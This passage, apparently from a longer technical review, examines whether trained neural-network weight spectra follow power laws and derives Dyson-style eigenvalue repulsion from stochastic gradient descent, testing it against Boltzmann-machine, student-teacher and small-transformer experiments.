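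The number of eigenvalues also affects whether a layer passes the test. For a true power law, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of tail eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney report a distance of 0.053 for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which would be unremarkable with 100 tail eigenvalues but far too large with 2,000. All four layers with 4,096 eigenvalues failed the test, and the two that passed have 1,000 or fewer. The rejected curves are still fairly accurate, since a distance of 0.053 means that the predicted share of the tail below any given size is off by at most about 5 percentage points. Thamm and colleagues conclude that α is a "heuristic tool" for characterizing spectra and not a genuine property of the tail.

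### Tests on 345 layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues extended the comparison to five larger pretrained models: the image classifiers ResNet34 and ViT, and the language models GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. For each layer, they compared the power law with four alternatives, including the stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Each cell below gives, in order, the number of layers for which the comparison favoured the power law, favoured the alternative or was undecided.

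| Model | Layers | Exponential | Log-normal | Truncated power law | Stretched exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 37 | 4 / 4 / 29 | 0 / 10 / 27 | 0 / 14 / 23 | 1 / 10 / 26 |
| ViT | 50 | 4 / 2 / 44 | 0 / 7 / 43 | 0 / 9 / 41 | 0 / 7 / 43 |
| GPT-2 | 49 | 7 / 3 / 39 | 0 / 3 / 46 | 0 / 7 / 42 | 1 / 3 / 45 |
| GPT-2 Large | 145 | 14 / 0 / 131 | 0 / 0 / 145 | 0 / 18 / 127 | 0 / 3 / 142 |
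| Pythia-1B | 64 | 5 / 0 / 59 | 0 / 0 / 64 | 0 / 2 / 62 | 1 / 0 / 63 |
| All | 345 | 34 / 9 / 302 | 0 / 20 / 325 | 0 / 50 / 295 | 3 / 23 / 319 |

(The paper prints 17 instead of 14 for ResNet34 and the truncated law, but its percentages and the total of 37 layers imply 14.)

The zeros are weaker evidence against a pure power law than they appear. A pure power law is a special case of a truncated one, so it can never fit better. A log-normal with a very large variance can also closely approximate a power law, so it is hard for the power law to fit better. The undecided cases are more informative, because in 302 of the 345 layers the test could not distinguish the power law even from an exponential. The test covers only the eigenvalues above a cut-off chosen to suit the power law, so this result does not mean that the whole spectrum looks exponential.

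The result was clearer when Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 digit-recognition networks, which gave 51,200 for each layer except the last. In every layer, the log-normal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential all fitted significantly better than the pure power law. Pooling probably didn't cause this, because a mixture of power laws with different exponents bends upwards on logarithmic axes, while these alternatives bend downwards. However, the networks are small and most of their layers have an average α above 4, so they are poor examples of the heavy-tailed phase that Martin and Mahoney describe in large models.

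All these tests treat eigenvalues as independent draws, but neighbouring eigenvalues repel each other, which spaces them more evenly. A spectrum that followed a power law should therefore lie closer to the power-law curve than an independent sample would. If this holds in the tail as well as in the bulk, the rejections by Thamm and colleagues are stronger evidence against a power law than their p-values suggest, and the two layers that passed are weaker evidence for one.

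### The effect of a matrix's shape

Even as a rough description, α is comparable between layers only if it measures the same thing in each. Hu and colleagues showed that it also depends on the aspect ratio m/n. The Marchenko–Pastur law explains why. For a matrix with independent entries, the upper edge of the spectrum is (1 + √r)² times the mean eigenvalue, which is 4 times the mean for a square matrix but only 2.1 times for a 512 × 100 matrix, the size of the final layer in a ResNet18 trained to recognize 100 categories. The narrower spectrum looks like a steeper tail. With the cut-off at the median eigenvalue, the fitting formula gives α of about 2.1 for an untrained, random square matrix and 3.8 for an untrained, random 512 × 100 matrix.

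The cut-off rule matters just as much. Mason-Williams and colleagues drew 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers and fitted them with WeightWatcher, the software Martin's group developed. Only a small share had α between 2 and 6. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether a square random layer looks well trained.

FARMS, a correction by Hu and colleagues, covers each matrix with overlapping windows of one fixed aspect ratio, pools the windows' eigenvalues and fits α to the pooled set. For convolutional layers, it averages several such fits. In randomly initialized ResNet34 and VGG19 networks, the usual method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, while FARMS gave nearly equal values. It also brought the exponents of trained 512 × 100 layers closer to those of other well-trained layers.

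Hu and colleagues then used the corrected α to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of a language model, LLaMA-7B. With 80 per cent of the weights removed, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 79.4 using the corrected α and 96.0 using the uncorrected one. In image classifiers, where α set the learning rate of each layer, accuracy rose by an average of between 0.14 and 0.32 percentage points.

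The correction can also hide real structure. By the threshold formula in the first section, a rank-one signal in a 512 × 100 matrix produces a spike once θ² exceeds 0.44σ². If the signal's strength is spread evenly over the rows, a 100 × 100 window contains about a fifth of both the signal and the noise, but the threshold is higher for a square matrix, so the signal produces a spike only if θ² exceeds σ². FARMS makes layers of different shapes easier to compare, but it does not recover a true exponent for each.

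### Which claims need a power law

Martin and Mahoney have never insisted on a pure power law. Their table lists a truncated power law as the best fit for 10 of the 32 image-classifier layers, all 10 in VGG networks. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022), which they co-wrote, acknowledges that it is often hard to predict which family of distributions will fit a spectrum best. It treats α as a "shape metric", a number that summarizes how a spectrum tapers off, and warns against using it where the fit is poor. It also reports fits to exponentials and truncated power laws, and finds the truncated fits more robust for suboptimally trained models. *SETOL* also allows for truncation.

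This is a reasonable defence of using α to rank layers or models. A ranking can be useful even if no tail is exactly a power law, provided that the same cut-off rule and a correction for shape apply to everything being ranked. Whether α ranks models correctly is an empirical question.

The defence does not cover claims about the exponent itself. In the truncated law λ⁻³e^(−0.1λ) from the first section, the local exponent is 3 + 0.1λ, which rises from 4 at λ = 10 to 7 at λ = 40. A pure power law fitted to that tail would give an α that depends on where the fit starts. A real power law is therefore needed to assign a layer to a Pareto universality class or to predict how its largest eigenvalue grows with matrix size. It is also needed for the comparison with critical systems, which assumes there is no characteristic scale, and for theories that predict a particular exponent or single out α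 = 2 as the ideal value.

Other claims need only a spectrum with a long upper tail. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) models trained spectra with the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur (HTMP) ensemble, a family of random matrix models that Hodgkinson and colleagues introduced, so it depends on how well that family fits the whole spectrum. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) define the tail as the top 1 per cent of singular directions. Their theorem uses the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which estimates how many eigenvalues make up most of the total. The ratio is 2.9 for the five eigenvalues in the example above, and computing it requires no cut-off or assumption about the shape of the tail. They also used a fitted α below 2.5 to help select which layers to edit, so errors in α could affect that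 selection but not the theorem.

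## How Dyson Brownian motion follows from stochastic gradient descent

A fitted exponent describes the eigenvalue distribution after training, but explaining how the eigenvalues evolved requires an equation of motion. Dyson's equation came from nuclear physics, where random symmetric matrices modeled the energy levels of atomic nuclei. Aarts and colleagues adapted it to weight matrices.

### Dyson's model

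Physicists already knew the joint distribution of the eigenvalues x₁, …, xₙ of a symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries. It is the same as the distribution of n electric charges that slide along a line at a fixed temperature, as Song, Yao and Yuan (2021) explain in their survey *Recent advances on eigenvalues of matrix-valued stochastic processes*. The energy of the charges is

E = −Σ ln|xᵢ − xⱼ| + Σ xᵢ²/(2a²),

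where the first sum runs over pairs. It makes the charges repel each other with a force of one over their distance, and the second sum pulls each charge towards zero like a spring. An arrangement has a probability proportional to e^(−βE), so each pair contributes a factor |xᵢ − xⱼ| to the power β. The value of β is 1 for real matrices, which include weight matrices, and 2 for complex ones.

This distribution describes only the equilibrium. Dyson added motion by letting each matrix entry take small, independent random steps while drifting back towards zero. The eigenvalues then move just as the charges would, taking random steps while being pulled towards zero and repelling each other. Their distribution approaches the equilibrium from any starting arrangement. Song and colleagues also prove that the eigenvalues of a real or complex matrix never collide. Collisions happen when β is below 1.

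### From a training step to a change in X

For the whole matrix, the SGD step from the first section is

Wᵢⱼ → Wᵢⱼ − ηGᵢⱼ + (η/√B) √vᵢⱼ ξᵢⱼ,

where Gᵢⱼ is the gradient over all the data, vᵢⱼ is its variance from one example to the next, and ξᵢⱼ is a random number from a standard Gaussian. When W changes by δW, X = WᵀW changes by

δX = δWᵀW + WᵀδW + δWᵀδW.

Aarts and colleagues keep the first two terms and drop the third. The change in X then also has a systematic part and a symmetric random part.

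For simplicity, they assume that the entries of this symmetric noise are independent, with variance 2A/B on the diagonal and A/B elsewhere, where A is the noise strength and B is the batch size. Independent Gaussian noise with these variances has the same distribution after any rotation of the axes. One can therefore work out each step in the axes where X is diagonal, rotating to new axes before the next step.

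### Where the repulsion comes from

A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Adding 0.2 to both off-diagonal positions moves the eigenvalues apart, to 2 ± √1.04, or about 3.02 and 0.98. Subtracting 0.2 instead gives the same result. A random off-diagonal change therefore pushes the eigenvalues apart even if its average is zero.

Second-order perturbation theory, which expands the eigenvalues in powers of a small change, gives the size of the push. If the eigenvalues are λ₁ and λ₂ and the off-diagonal change is b, the first eigenvalue moves by b²/(λ₁ − λ₂) and the second by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the example this is 0.04/2 = 0.02. Averaging over the noise replaces b² by its variance. In a larger matrix, each eigenvalue gets one such term from every other eigenvalue. The intuition, which Park, Favoni and colleagues (2024) give in *Random Matrix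 Theory for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, is that the rotation that diagonalizes X does not, in general, diagonalize the noise.

Eigenvalues also repel each other when a symmetric matrix changes smoothly, without noise. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) gives the formula for this case, where the repulsion appears in the eigenvalues' acceleration. With random steps, it appears in their average velocity, because the squares of N independent random steps add up in proportion to N. Cutting a smooth motion into N pieces instead makes each square N² times smaller, so the sum of the squares vanishes as the pieces shrink.

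Putting the parts together gives the eigenvalue equation of Aarts and colleagues:

λᵢ → λᵢ + ηKᵢ + (η²/B) Σ A/(λᵢ − λⱼ) + (η/√B) √(2A) ξᵢ,

where the sum runs over all j other than i. The drift ηKᵢ comes from the mean gradient and moves the eigenvalue towards lower loss. The sum is the repulsion. The last term is the random step, which comes from the diagonal of the noise.

The repulsion in a single step is small because it has an extra factor of η. Over the roughly 1/η steps that the drift needs to cover a fixed distance, the repulsion adds up to (η/B)A divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, while the random steps add up to about √(ηA/B). These totals are comparable when the gap is about √(ηA/B), and the repulsion has little effect on eigenvalues much further apart than that.

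### The Coulomb gas and the ratio η/B

If training continues for long enough at a constant learning rate, the joint distribution P of the eigenvalues may stop changing. In the simplest such state, the spreading due to noise exactly balances the drift and the repulsion for every eigenvalue:

(η²A/B) ∂P/∂λᵢ = [ηKᵢ + (η²A/B) Σ 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ)] P.

Dividing both sides by (η²A/B)P gives

∂ ln P/∂λᵢ = Kᵢ / (Aη/B) + Σ 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ).

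Only the ratio η/B is left. Suppose that each drift is the downhill slope of a potential, Kᵢ = −dVᵢ/dλᵢ, where Vᵢ depends on λᵢ alone. Integrating then gives the Coulomb gas,

P ∝ Π |λᵢ − λⱼ| × exp(−Σ Vᵢ(λᵢ) / (Aη/B)),

with the product over pairs. Near a minimum where the potential has curvature Ω, an eigenvalue that is far from the others scatters around its target with variance (η/B)A/Ω.

Practitioners had already found by trial that they could raise the learning rate η and the batch size B in proportion without changing the result, which they call the linear scaling rule. In this derivation, the rule follows from how noise enters a matrix. It applies only to the final distribution, since doubling both η and B reaches the same distribution in about half as many steps.

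The ratio η/B acts only partly like a temperature, although physicists often call it one. Heating a real gas of charges weakens the effects of both the repulsion and the spring, because both energies are divided by the temperature. In the weight matrix, the repulsion comes from the same noise as the random steps and grows with it. Changing η/B therefore rescales the gaps between nearby eigenvalues, but the strength of the repulsion relative to the noise stays the same, and the factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| keeps the power 1.

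In Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment, η/B rose by a factor of 250. If the curvature and the gradient variance stay the same, the formula predicts that this increase makes each eigenvalue scatter about 16 times more widely around its target. The formula does not explain why the spectrum should have a long upper tail.

### Two eigenvalues with the same target

Aarts and colleagues work out the smallest case in full. A student network, which is just a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix W, learns to copy a fixed teacher matrix from random inputs. The eigenvalues here are those of W itself. The drift of each is its distance from the teacher's eigenvalue, so the gap S between them changes in one step by

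−η(S − δ) + (2η²/B) A/S + noise,

where δ is the gap between the teacher's eigenvalues. Once the distribution is stationary, the average change is zero, and therefore

⟨S⟩ = δ + (2ηA/B) ⟨1/S⟩.

If the teacher's eigenvalues are equal, δ is zero and S follows the Wigner surmise, for which ⟨1/S⟩ = π/(2⟨S⟩). The mean gap is then

⟨S⟩ = √(πηA/B).

With η = 0.1, B = 10 and A = 1, the gap between the two eigenvalues is √0.0314, or 0.18. Doubling both η and B leaves it unchanged. The student therefore never learns to make the two eigenvalues equal, however long it trains, and making the gap ten times smaller requires reducing η/B by a factor of 100.

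When the targets differ, the repulsion matters much less. Aarts and colleagues also use the relation ⟨1/S⟩ = π/(2⟨S⟩) in this case, which gives 1.03 for δ = 1 and the same settings. But the surmise no longer holds here, and integrating the Coulomb gas directly gives 1.02.

The noise had to be added by hand because the batch noise in this model disappears as the student approaches the teacher. A student that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on each one. The same would happen in any network that fits its training data perfectly, and the repulsion caused by the noise would disappear too. A constant A is therefore a better description of networks that still make errors on their training data than of those that make none.

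### The exact equation for a rectangular matrix

The dropped term δWᵀδW is as large as the repulsion, since both are quadratic in the noise. Keeping it still gives an exact equation if the noise in W is isotropic, meaning that all entries receive independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. This variance is 2ηD per unit of time, where D is a diffusion constant. If one step counts as one unit, D = ηv/(2B), so D also contains the ratio η/B.

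Rotate the axes so that W has its singular values σᵢ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let ω be the noise matrix in these axes. The first two terms of δX have off-diagonal entries σᵢωᵢⱼ + σⱼωⱼᵢ. Their variance is 2ηD(λᵢ + λⱼ), because λᵢ = σᵢ², and perturbation theory turns this into a repulsion of 2ηD(λᵢ + λⱼ)/(λᵢ − λⱼ). The diagonal entries, 2σᵢωᵢᵢ, have variance 8ηDλᵢ and supply the random steps. Each diagonal entry of δWᵀδW is a sum of m squares with average 2ηDm. Without a gradient, the eigenvalues therefore follow

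dλᵢ = 2ηD [m + Σ (λᵢ + λⱼ)/(λᵢ − λⱼ)] dt + 2√(2ηDλᵢ) dbᵢ,

where dbᵢ is a random increment of variance dt. This is the Wishart process, which Marie-France Bru studied around 1990. *Finite Free Point Processes* (2022) gives the same equation for noise of unit variance. According to *Boundary behavior of a constrained Brownian motion between reflecting-repellent walls* (2009), the eigenvalues never collide, and the smallest never reaches zero if m is at least n + 1.

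The main difference from Dyson's version is that larger eigenvalues take larger random steps. For two neighbours close to a common value λ, the repulsion and the noise both grow in proportion to λ. Both terms match the equation of Aarts and colleagues with η²A/B replaced by 4ηDλ, so the gaps between neighbours follow the same law.

The other difference is a steady outward push on the eigenvalues. The repulsion terms cancel in pairs in the sum of all the eigenvalues, and this sum grows at a rate of 2ηDmn because it equals the sum of the mn squared entries of W, each of which grows by 2ηD per unit of time on average. In the equation without δWᵀδW, noise alone leaves the average total unchanged.

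In the Wishart process, isotropic noise adds independent Gaussian numbers of equal variance to a matrix of independent entries. The result is another matrix of independent entries with a larger variance, so the spectrum of a large matrix stays on a Marchenko–Pastur curve, which widens. In the toy transformer from the first section, noise that doubled the variance of the entries would move the edges from 0.083 and 0.75 to 0.17 and 1.5. Isotropic noise alone would not create a tail or even a spike, despite the repulsion between eigenvalues. A tail or spike has to come from the gradient or from noise that is not isotropic.

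### An error in a published equation

Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) set out to derive the exact equation for the same isotropic noise in *From SGD to Spectra*. To compare the two, it helps to rewrite the bracket in the Wishart equation, using (λᵢ + λⱼ)/(λᵢ − λⱼ) = 2λᵢ/(λᵢ − λⱼ) − 1. The drift becomes

2ηD(m − n + 1) + 4ηD Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ − λⱼ),

whereas the published drift, without the gradient term, is

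ηD(m − n + 3) + 2ηD Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ − λⱼ).

The case n = 1 can be checked without matrix theory. W is then a vector of m entries, and its only eigenvalue is its squared length. Noise of variance 2ηD in each entry must raise the average squared length at a rate of 2ηDm. The Wishart equation gives this rate, as 2ηD(m − 1 + 1). The published equation gives ηD(m + 2), which is correct only if m = 2. For m = 64, it gives 66ηD instead of 128ηD.

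The mistake is in the formula for the Laplacian of a singular value, which is the sum of its second derivatives with respect to the entries of W. When n = 1, W is a vector and its singular value σ is its length. The Laplacian of σ is then (m − 1)/σ, but the published formula gives m/(2σ).

| | Wishart process | Olsen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part of the drift | 2ηD(m − n + 1) | ηD(m − n + 3) |
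| Factor in front of the repulsion | 4ηD | 2ηD |
| Growth of the squared length when n = 1 | 2ηDm | ηD(m + 2) |
| Growth of the sum of all eigenvalues | 2ηDmn | ηDn(m + 2) |
| Density of very small gaps S | Proportional to S | Proportional to √S |

The last row has the most serious consequence. Halving the repulsion without changing the noise sets β to 1/2, although Olsen and colleagues describe their process as having β = 1. Eigenvalues with β = 1/2 can collide, and their gaps do not follow the Wigner surmise. Thamm and colleagues could not reject the Wigner surmise for any of the trained layers they tested. The incorrect constant m − n + 3 also appears in the gamma-shaped stationary distribution that Olsen and colleagues derive for the singular values.

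The repulsion exists despite the error, and Olsen and colleagues themselves note that "Wishart process" is the more precise name for what they describe. Still, the equation has begun to circulate. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) contrasts the "heuristic" arguments of Aarts and colleagues with a derivation by Olsen and colleagues that it calls rigorous.

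### Noise in real training

The derivation assumes that batch noise is Gaussian and isotropic. The Gaussian assumption is less worrying because the eigenvalues respond to the sum of many steps, and such sums become Gaussian if the variance is finite, even though the average over a batch of two examples may be far from Gaussian. However, some researchers have reported gradient noise so heavy-tailed that the sums may not become Gaussian. Occasional large jumps would then dominate the motion, and Dyson's equation would not apply.

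The assumption that the noise is isotropic fails more clearly. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is the product of a column of error signals and a row of inputs, so it has rank one, and the gradient for a batch of B examples has rank at most B. The MiniAlexNet layer in Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment has 384 singular values. With a batch size of 2, each gradient acts in at most two directions, while isotropic noise would act in all 384 at every step. The assumption is therefore least accurate in the runs that came closest to a heavy tail. Different batches act in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cover all directions equally. Earlier studies found that the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

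In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) use a more general equation that gives each pair of eigenvalues its own noise strength Vᵢⱼ:

dλᵢ/dt = Kᵢ + (η/B) Σ Vᵢⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ) + √((η/B)Vᵢᵢ) ξᵢ.

Isotropic symmetric noise has Vᵢᵢ = 2Vᵢⱼ. Weaker off-diagonal noise reduces repulsion relative to the random steps, but this does not lead to collisions, because the eigenvectors of two nearly equal eigenvalues turn very quickly and so Vᵢᵢ and Vᵢⱼ change as the gap closes. As in the first section, closing a gap takes two coincidences among the entries, and the density of small gaps stays proportional to S as long as the entries have a smooth joint distribution. Anisotropic noise can therefore change the spectrum on a large scale without changing this proportionality.

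### What the potential leaves out

The Coulomb gas also requires a separate potential for each eigenvalue. Aarts and colleagues allow for a joint potential that depends on all the eigenvalues, and they expect the main conclusions to still hold. The greater difficulty is that the loss also depends on the singular vectors. With uᵢ and vᵢ as the left and right singular vectors, the gradient G changes λᵢ at a rate proportional to −2σᵢuᵢᵀGvᵢ. This rate changes when the vectors rotate, even if the eigenvalues stay fixed. An equation for the eigenvalues alone is therefore complete only if the loss does not depend on the vectors, as with a penalty on the squared weights, or if the vectors have stopped changing.

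The 2024 paper by Park and colleagues contains an example of the second kind. A student network with two linear layers learns to copy a teacher, and only the first layer trains. Once its singular vectors line up with the teacher's, each eigenvalue follows

dλᵢ/dt = 2aᵢ(√(κᵢλᵢ) − λᵢ),

where κᵢ is the teacher's eigenvalue. This drift does come from a separate potential, aᵢ(λᵢ² − (4/3)√κᵢ λᵢ^(3/2)), with its minimum at κᵢ. But the potential is a result of the alignment, and it does not describe the earlier stage in which the network finds the right directions.

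The same example shows why treating one layer at a time is risky. The rate aᵢ depends on the second-layer weights, which the experiment holds fixed. In ordinary training those weights change too, so the potential changes shape as the eigenvalues move in it. Park, Lucini and Aarts likewise train only the middle layer of a three-layer network. Aarts and colleagues list the coupling between layers as an open problem.

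### Whether a stationary state exists

The stationary distribution depends on η and B only through the ratio η/B, but training may not reach a stationary distribution. Park and colleagues examined this in their three-layer network, whose trainable matrix has 16 eigenvalues. They varied η/B from 1/32 to 64 and ran every network for 100,000 steps. At low η/B and with small starting weights, the eigenvalues settled around those of the teacher. Above an η/B of about 1, the gaps between eigenvalues kept growing, and in the noisiest runs the distance between the smallest and largest eigenvalues grew from about 0.04 to about a million.

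The proposed explanation for the boundary is an equation for the average gap S, in which a restoring pull from the loss opposes a repulsion proportional to (η/B)/S. The gap settles only if the pull overcomes the repulsion. The calculated boundary matches the simulations quite well, although the calculation evaluates the pull in the axes of the mean gradient. The derivation requires the axes of X, which may differ.

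Large starting weights caused a different failure. The units saturated, the gradients became very small at the start, and the eigenvalues moved slowly without ever converging. A spectrum that has almost stopped changing therefore may not be a Coulomb gas. Most large networks also train with a learning rate schedule, so the distribution they are approaching keeps changing.

Most of them use Adam or a variant instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is about √(v/B), so the random part of each step is about η whatever the batch size, while the systematic part grows with √B. For a single weight near a minimum, the same calculation then gives a variance proportional to η/√B instead of η/B. Keeping that variance fixed when the batch size is quadrupled would mean doubling the learning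 rate. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues, who trained their toy transformer with AdamW, say only that the dependence on the two settings is "more involved".

### The objection that SGD is not Brownian motion

Halving the learning rate η in SGD halves both the drift and the random part of each step, whereas halving the time step in Brownian motion halves the drift but divides the random part only by √2. If η goes to zero at a fixed batch size B, the noise disappears and only smooth gradient descent remains. Park, Lucini and Aarts get a continuous equation with noise by sending η and B to zero together at a fixed ratio. No sequence of real training runs follows this limit, because a batch must contain at least one example. The continuous equation can therefore only approximate SGD at small η.

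*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes SGD as deterministic descent on a loss surface that changes with every batch. It uses the exact update to derive how the probability distribution of the weights changes in one step, keeping all terms up to η², where η is the learning rate. The Langevin equation, the usual Brownian description, keeps the η² term from the variance of the gradient but drops the η² term from the square of the mean gradient.

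Their example has a single weight θ and a loss of Gθ + Hθ²/2. For each batch, the slope G has mean zero and variance d, and the curvature H has mean h and variance Γ. One step of SGD with learning rate η multiplies the variance of θ by (1 − ηh)² + η²Γ and adds η²d. The variance stays finite only if ηΓ is below h(2 − ηh), whereas the Langevin equation requires only that ηΓ be below 2h. For h = 1, η = 0.5 and Γ = 3.5, the Langevin equation predicts a stable variance of 2d, but under SGD the variance grows by more than 12.5 per cent at every step.

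The learning rate in this example is very large. At η = 0.01, SGD becomes unstable at Γ = 199 and the Langevin equation at Γ = 200. If the curvature doesn't vary between batches, the two differ only in that SGD's variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2), a correction that Aarts and colleagues also give. This raises the mean gap in the two-eigenvalue case from 0.177 to 0.182. Doubling both η and B raises the gap to 0.187, so the ratio η/B does not quite determine it.

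A more serious problem for the Coulomb gas is that in directions where the loss is nearly flat, the variance of the weights keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, so no stationary distribution forms. Ignashin and colleagues tested the theory on small language models. They started 50 SGD runs from the same trained weights of a 6.6-million-parameter model and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 most sharply curved directions. The spread levelled off at a value proportional to η, and the Langevin equation underestimated it by more at higher learning rates. They saw the continued growth in flat directions in a smaller model, for which they could compute all the curvatures. These results concern directions in the space of all weights, not eigenvalues of one matrix, and the theory applies only near a point where the average gradient is zero.

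The dropped term has a counterpart in the eigenvalue equation. The mean gradient generally has off-diagonal entries Kᵢⱼ in the axes of X, and perturbation theory squares them along with the noise. This adds a repulsion of η²Kᵢⱼ²/(λᵢ − λⱼ) to each step, which does not depend on the batch size. The extra repulsion is absent from the two-eigenvalue derivation by Aarts and colleagues because the mean gradient there is diagonal in the same axes as W. Its ratio to the repulsion from noise is BKᵢⱼ²/A, so it matters most early in training and with large batches. The eigenvalues still repel each other under those conditions, but η/B no longer sets the strength of the repulsion.

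## Experiments that test the Dyson description

The eigenvalue equation predicts that the distribution of gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues has the shape of the Wigner surmise, and that the size of the gaps grows as √(η/B). Many kinds of random matrix share this shape, so the size is the more demanding test. It is also harder to check, because it requires knowing the values at which the eigenvalues would settle without noise, and these are unknown for most networks. Aarts and colleagues therefore started with a model simple enough to calculate these values.

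### A Boltzmann machine with known targets

A restricted Boltzmann machine learns a probability distribution. Its weight matrix W connects a layer of visible units, which represent the data, to a layer of hidden units. Units within a layer are not connected. In the Gaussian version, every unit takes continuous values, and the visible units follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The inverse of its covariance matrix is μ²I − WWᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and μ² is a constant that Aarts and colleagues set to 9. Training adjusts W until this inverse matches that of the data. If the data's inverse covariance has an eigenvalue κ, the corresponding eigenvalue of X should therefore end at 9 − κ.

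The machine had 10 visible and 10 hidden units. The data came from a standard physics model, a non-interacting field on a ring of ten points. For this model, κ takes the values 4 and 8 once each and 4.38, 5.38, 6.62 and 7.62 twice each. The target eigenvalues of X are therefore 5 and 1, plus equal pairs at 4.62, 3.62, 2.38 and 1.38. Repulsion between eigenvalues should keep the machine from ever learning equal values for a pair.

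The gradient in this model is the difference between the correlations in the data and those in the machine's own distribution. The program estimates the machine's correlations from random samples, so the gradient is noisy even when the machine matches the data perfectly. Aarts and colleagues trained 7,500 machines at each setting, with learning rates η from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes B from 4 to 64. Those ranges allow η/B to vary by a factor of up to 160.

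All four pairs of eigenvalues split, and the raw gaps of each pair fitted a surmise whose only free parameter was the mean gap. After division by that mean, all four histograms fell on the same curve. The positions of the eigenvalues also had the predicted distribution. For two repelling eigenvalues with the same target, the combined histogram should be broader and flatter than a Gaussian. One measure of this is ⟨x⁴⟩/(3⟨x²⟩²) − 1, where x is the distance from the centre. This quantity is 0 for a Gaussian and −4/27 (about −0.148) for such a pair, and Park and colleagues report excellent agreement with the value for a pair. The eigenvalues at 5 and 1, which have no partner, followed Gaussians.

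The mean gap and the width of the histogram both grew in proportion to √(η/B), whether the learning rate or the batch size changed. Aarts and colleagues used the variance of the gradient and the curvature of the potential to calculate that the squared width is proportional to (η/B)(9 − κ), so the theory also predicts how the gaps differ between pairs. The pair at 4.62 should have gaps √(4.62/1.38) = 1.8 times as wide as those of the pair at 1.38, and the measured gaps varied with κ as predicted. The researchers fitted the constant of proportionality, so the experiment tests how the gaps scale but not their absolute size.

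They also found that the average positions of the eigenvalues were displaced from their targets, and that this displacement shrank as η/B approached zero. They attributed it to repulsion between all ten eigenvalues. The displacement is weaker evidence than the split pairs, because the potential in this model is steeper on one side of its minimum than on the other, so even an eigenvalue on its own would have its average position shifted in proportion to η/B.

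An explicit formula for the drift is what makes the model useful. Once the singular vectors line up with those of the data, the mean gradient moves an eigenvalue λ at the rate

λ (1/κ − 1/(9 − λ)),

which vanishes at λ = 9 − κ. Close to that point, deviations shrink at a rate of (9 − κ)/κ², which is 0.31 for the eigenvalue heading for 5 and 0.016 for the one heading for 1. The machine therefore learns its largest eigenvalue about 20 times faster than its smallest. To a first approximation, noise changes how widely an eigenvalue scatters around its target but not how quickly it arrives.

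This experiment is the most complete test of the Dyson description, since the noise is genuine, the targets are known and both training settings were varied. However, it has no bearing on heavy tails. The machine defines a probability distribution only if the inverse covariance stays positive, so every eigenvalue of X must stay below 9. The eigenvalues start roughly between 0 and 4, and training moves them to ten values between 1 and 5 set by the data.

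### Students with artificial noise

Aarts and colleagues also simulated the two-eigenvalue model of the previous section, with its artificial noise of strength A. For a teacher with two equal eigenvalues, the predicted mean gap is √π times √(ηA/B). They varied η, A and B independently and found that the mean gap increased linearly with √(ηA/B), with a slope of 1.87, compared with the predicted √π ≈ 1.77.

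The difference of about 5 per cent probably comes from the finite size of the training steps, as they suggest. Their correction for a single variable, applied here, multiplies the slope by 1/√(1 − η/2). At a learning rate η of about 0.2, this would account for the whole difference.

The agreement confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about neural networks, because the simulation's noise satisfies the theory's assumptions by construction. Each step multiplies the difference between student and teacher by 1 − η and adds fresh symmetric Gaussian noise, so the difference becomes a Gaussian random matrix. The surmise is exact for a 2 × 2 matrix of this kind, according to *Appearance of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning* (2021).

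Park and colleagues then trained 500 of the two-layer students described earlier, in which the fixed second-layer weights Z make the two eigenvalues learn at different speeds, roughly according to the diagonal entries of ZᵀZ. In one example these entries were 0.03 and 1.30. The team again had to add the noise by hand. The single-layer theory, in which both eigenvalues scatter equally widely, did not fit the histogram of eigenvalues, which had a higher peak and wider tails than the theory predicted. A version with a separate width for each eigenvalue fitted well.

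The gaps still followed the surmise, with a mean set by the average of the two squared widths. The widths from the histogram agreed with the width from the gaps. A neighbouring layer can therefore change the density of eigenvalues without changing the shape of the gap distribution. The wider tails in this experiment arise because the histogram combines a narrow distribution with a broad one. Both fall off as fast as a Gaussian, so the tails are not power laws.

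### A small transformer

The third model is the toy transformer from the first section, a "nano-GPT" with about 210,000 parameters. It has four blocks with four attention heads each, and every head has a key, a query and a value matrix. Aarts and colleagues trained it with AdamW for 5,000 iterations and repeated the training at least 50 times. They focused on the key matrices.

Aarts and colleagues report that, after unfolding, the gaps in the first layer's key matrix agreed well with the surmise at the start, after 1,000 iterations and after 5,000, but they give no test statistic. The density changed a great deal over the same period. The researchers fitted it with a Marchenko–Pastur curve that has two free parameters, the scale σ² and the share of the eigenvalues that the curve covers. The scale rose from 1/3 to nearly 1 in some layers, which would move the upper edge from 0.75 to about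 2.25. The share fell, leaving between 15 and 25 per cent of the spectral weight in a tail above the curve. Each matrix has only 16 eigenvalues, so its tail contains two to four, too few to determine the tail's shape without pooling many runs.

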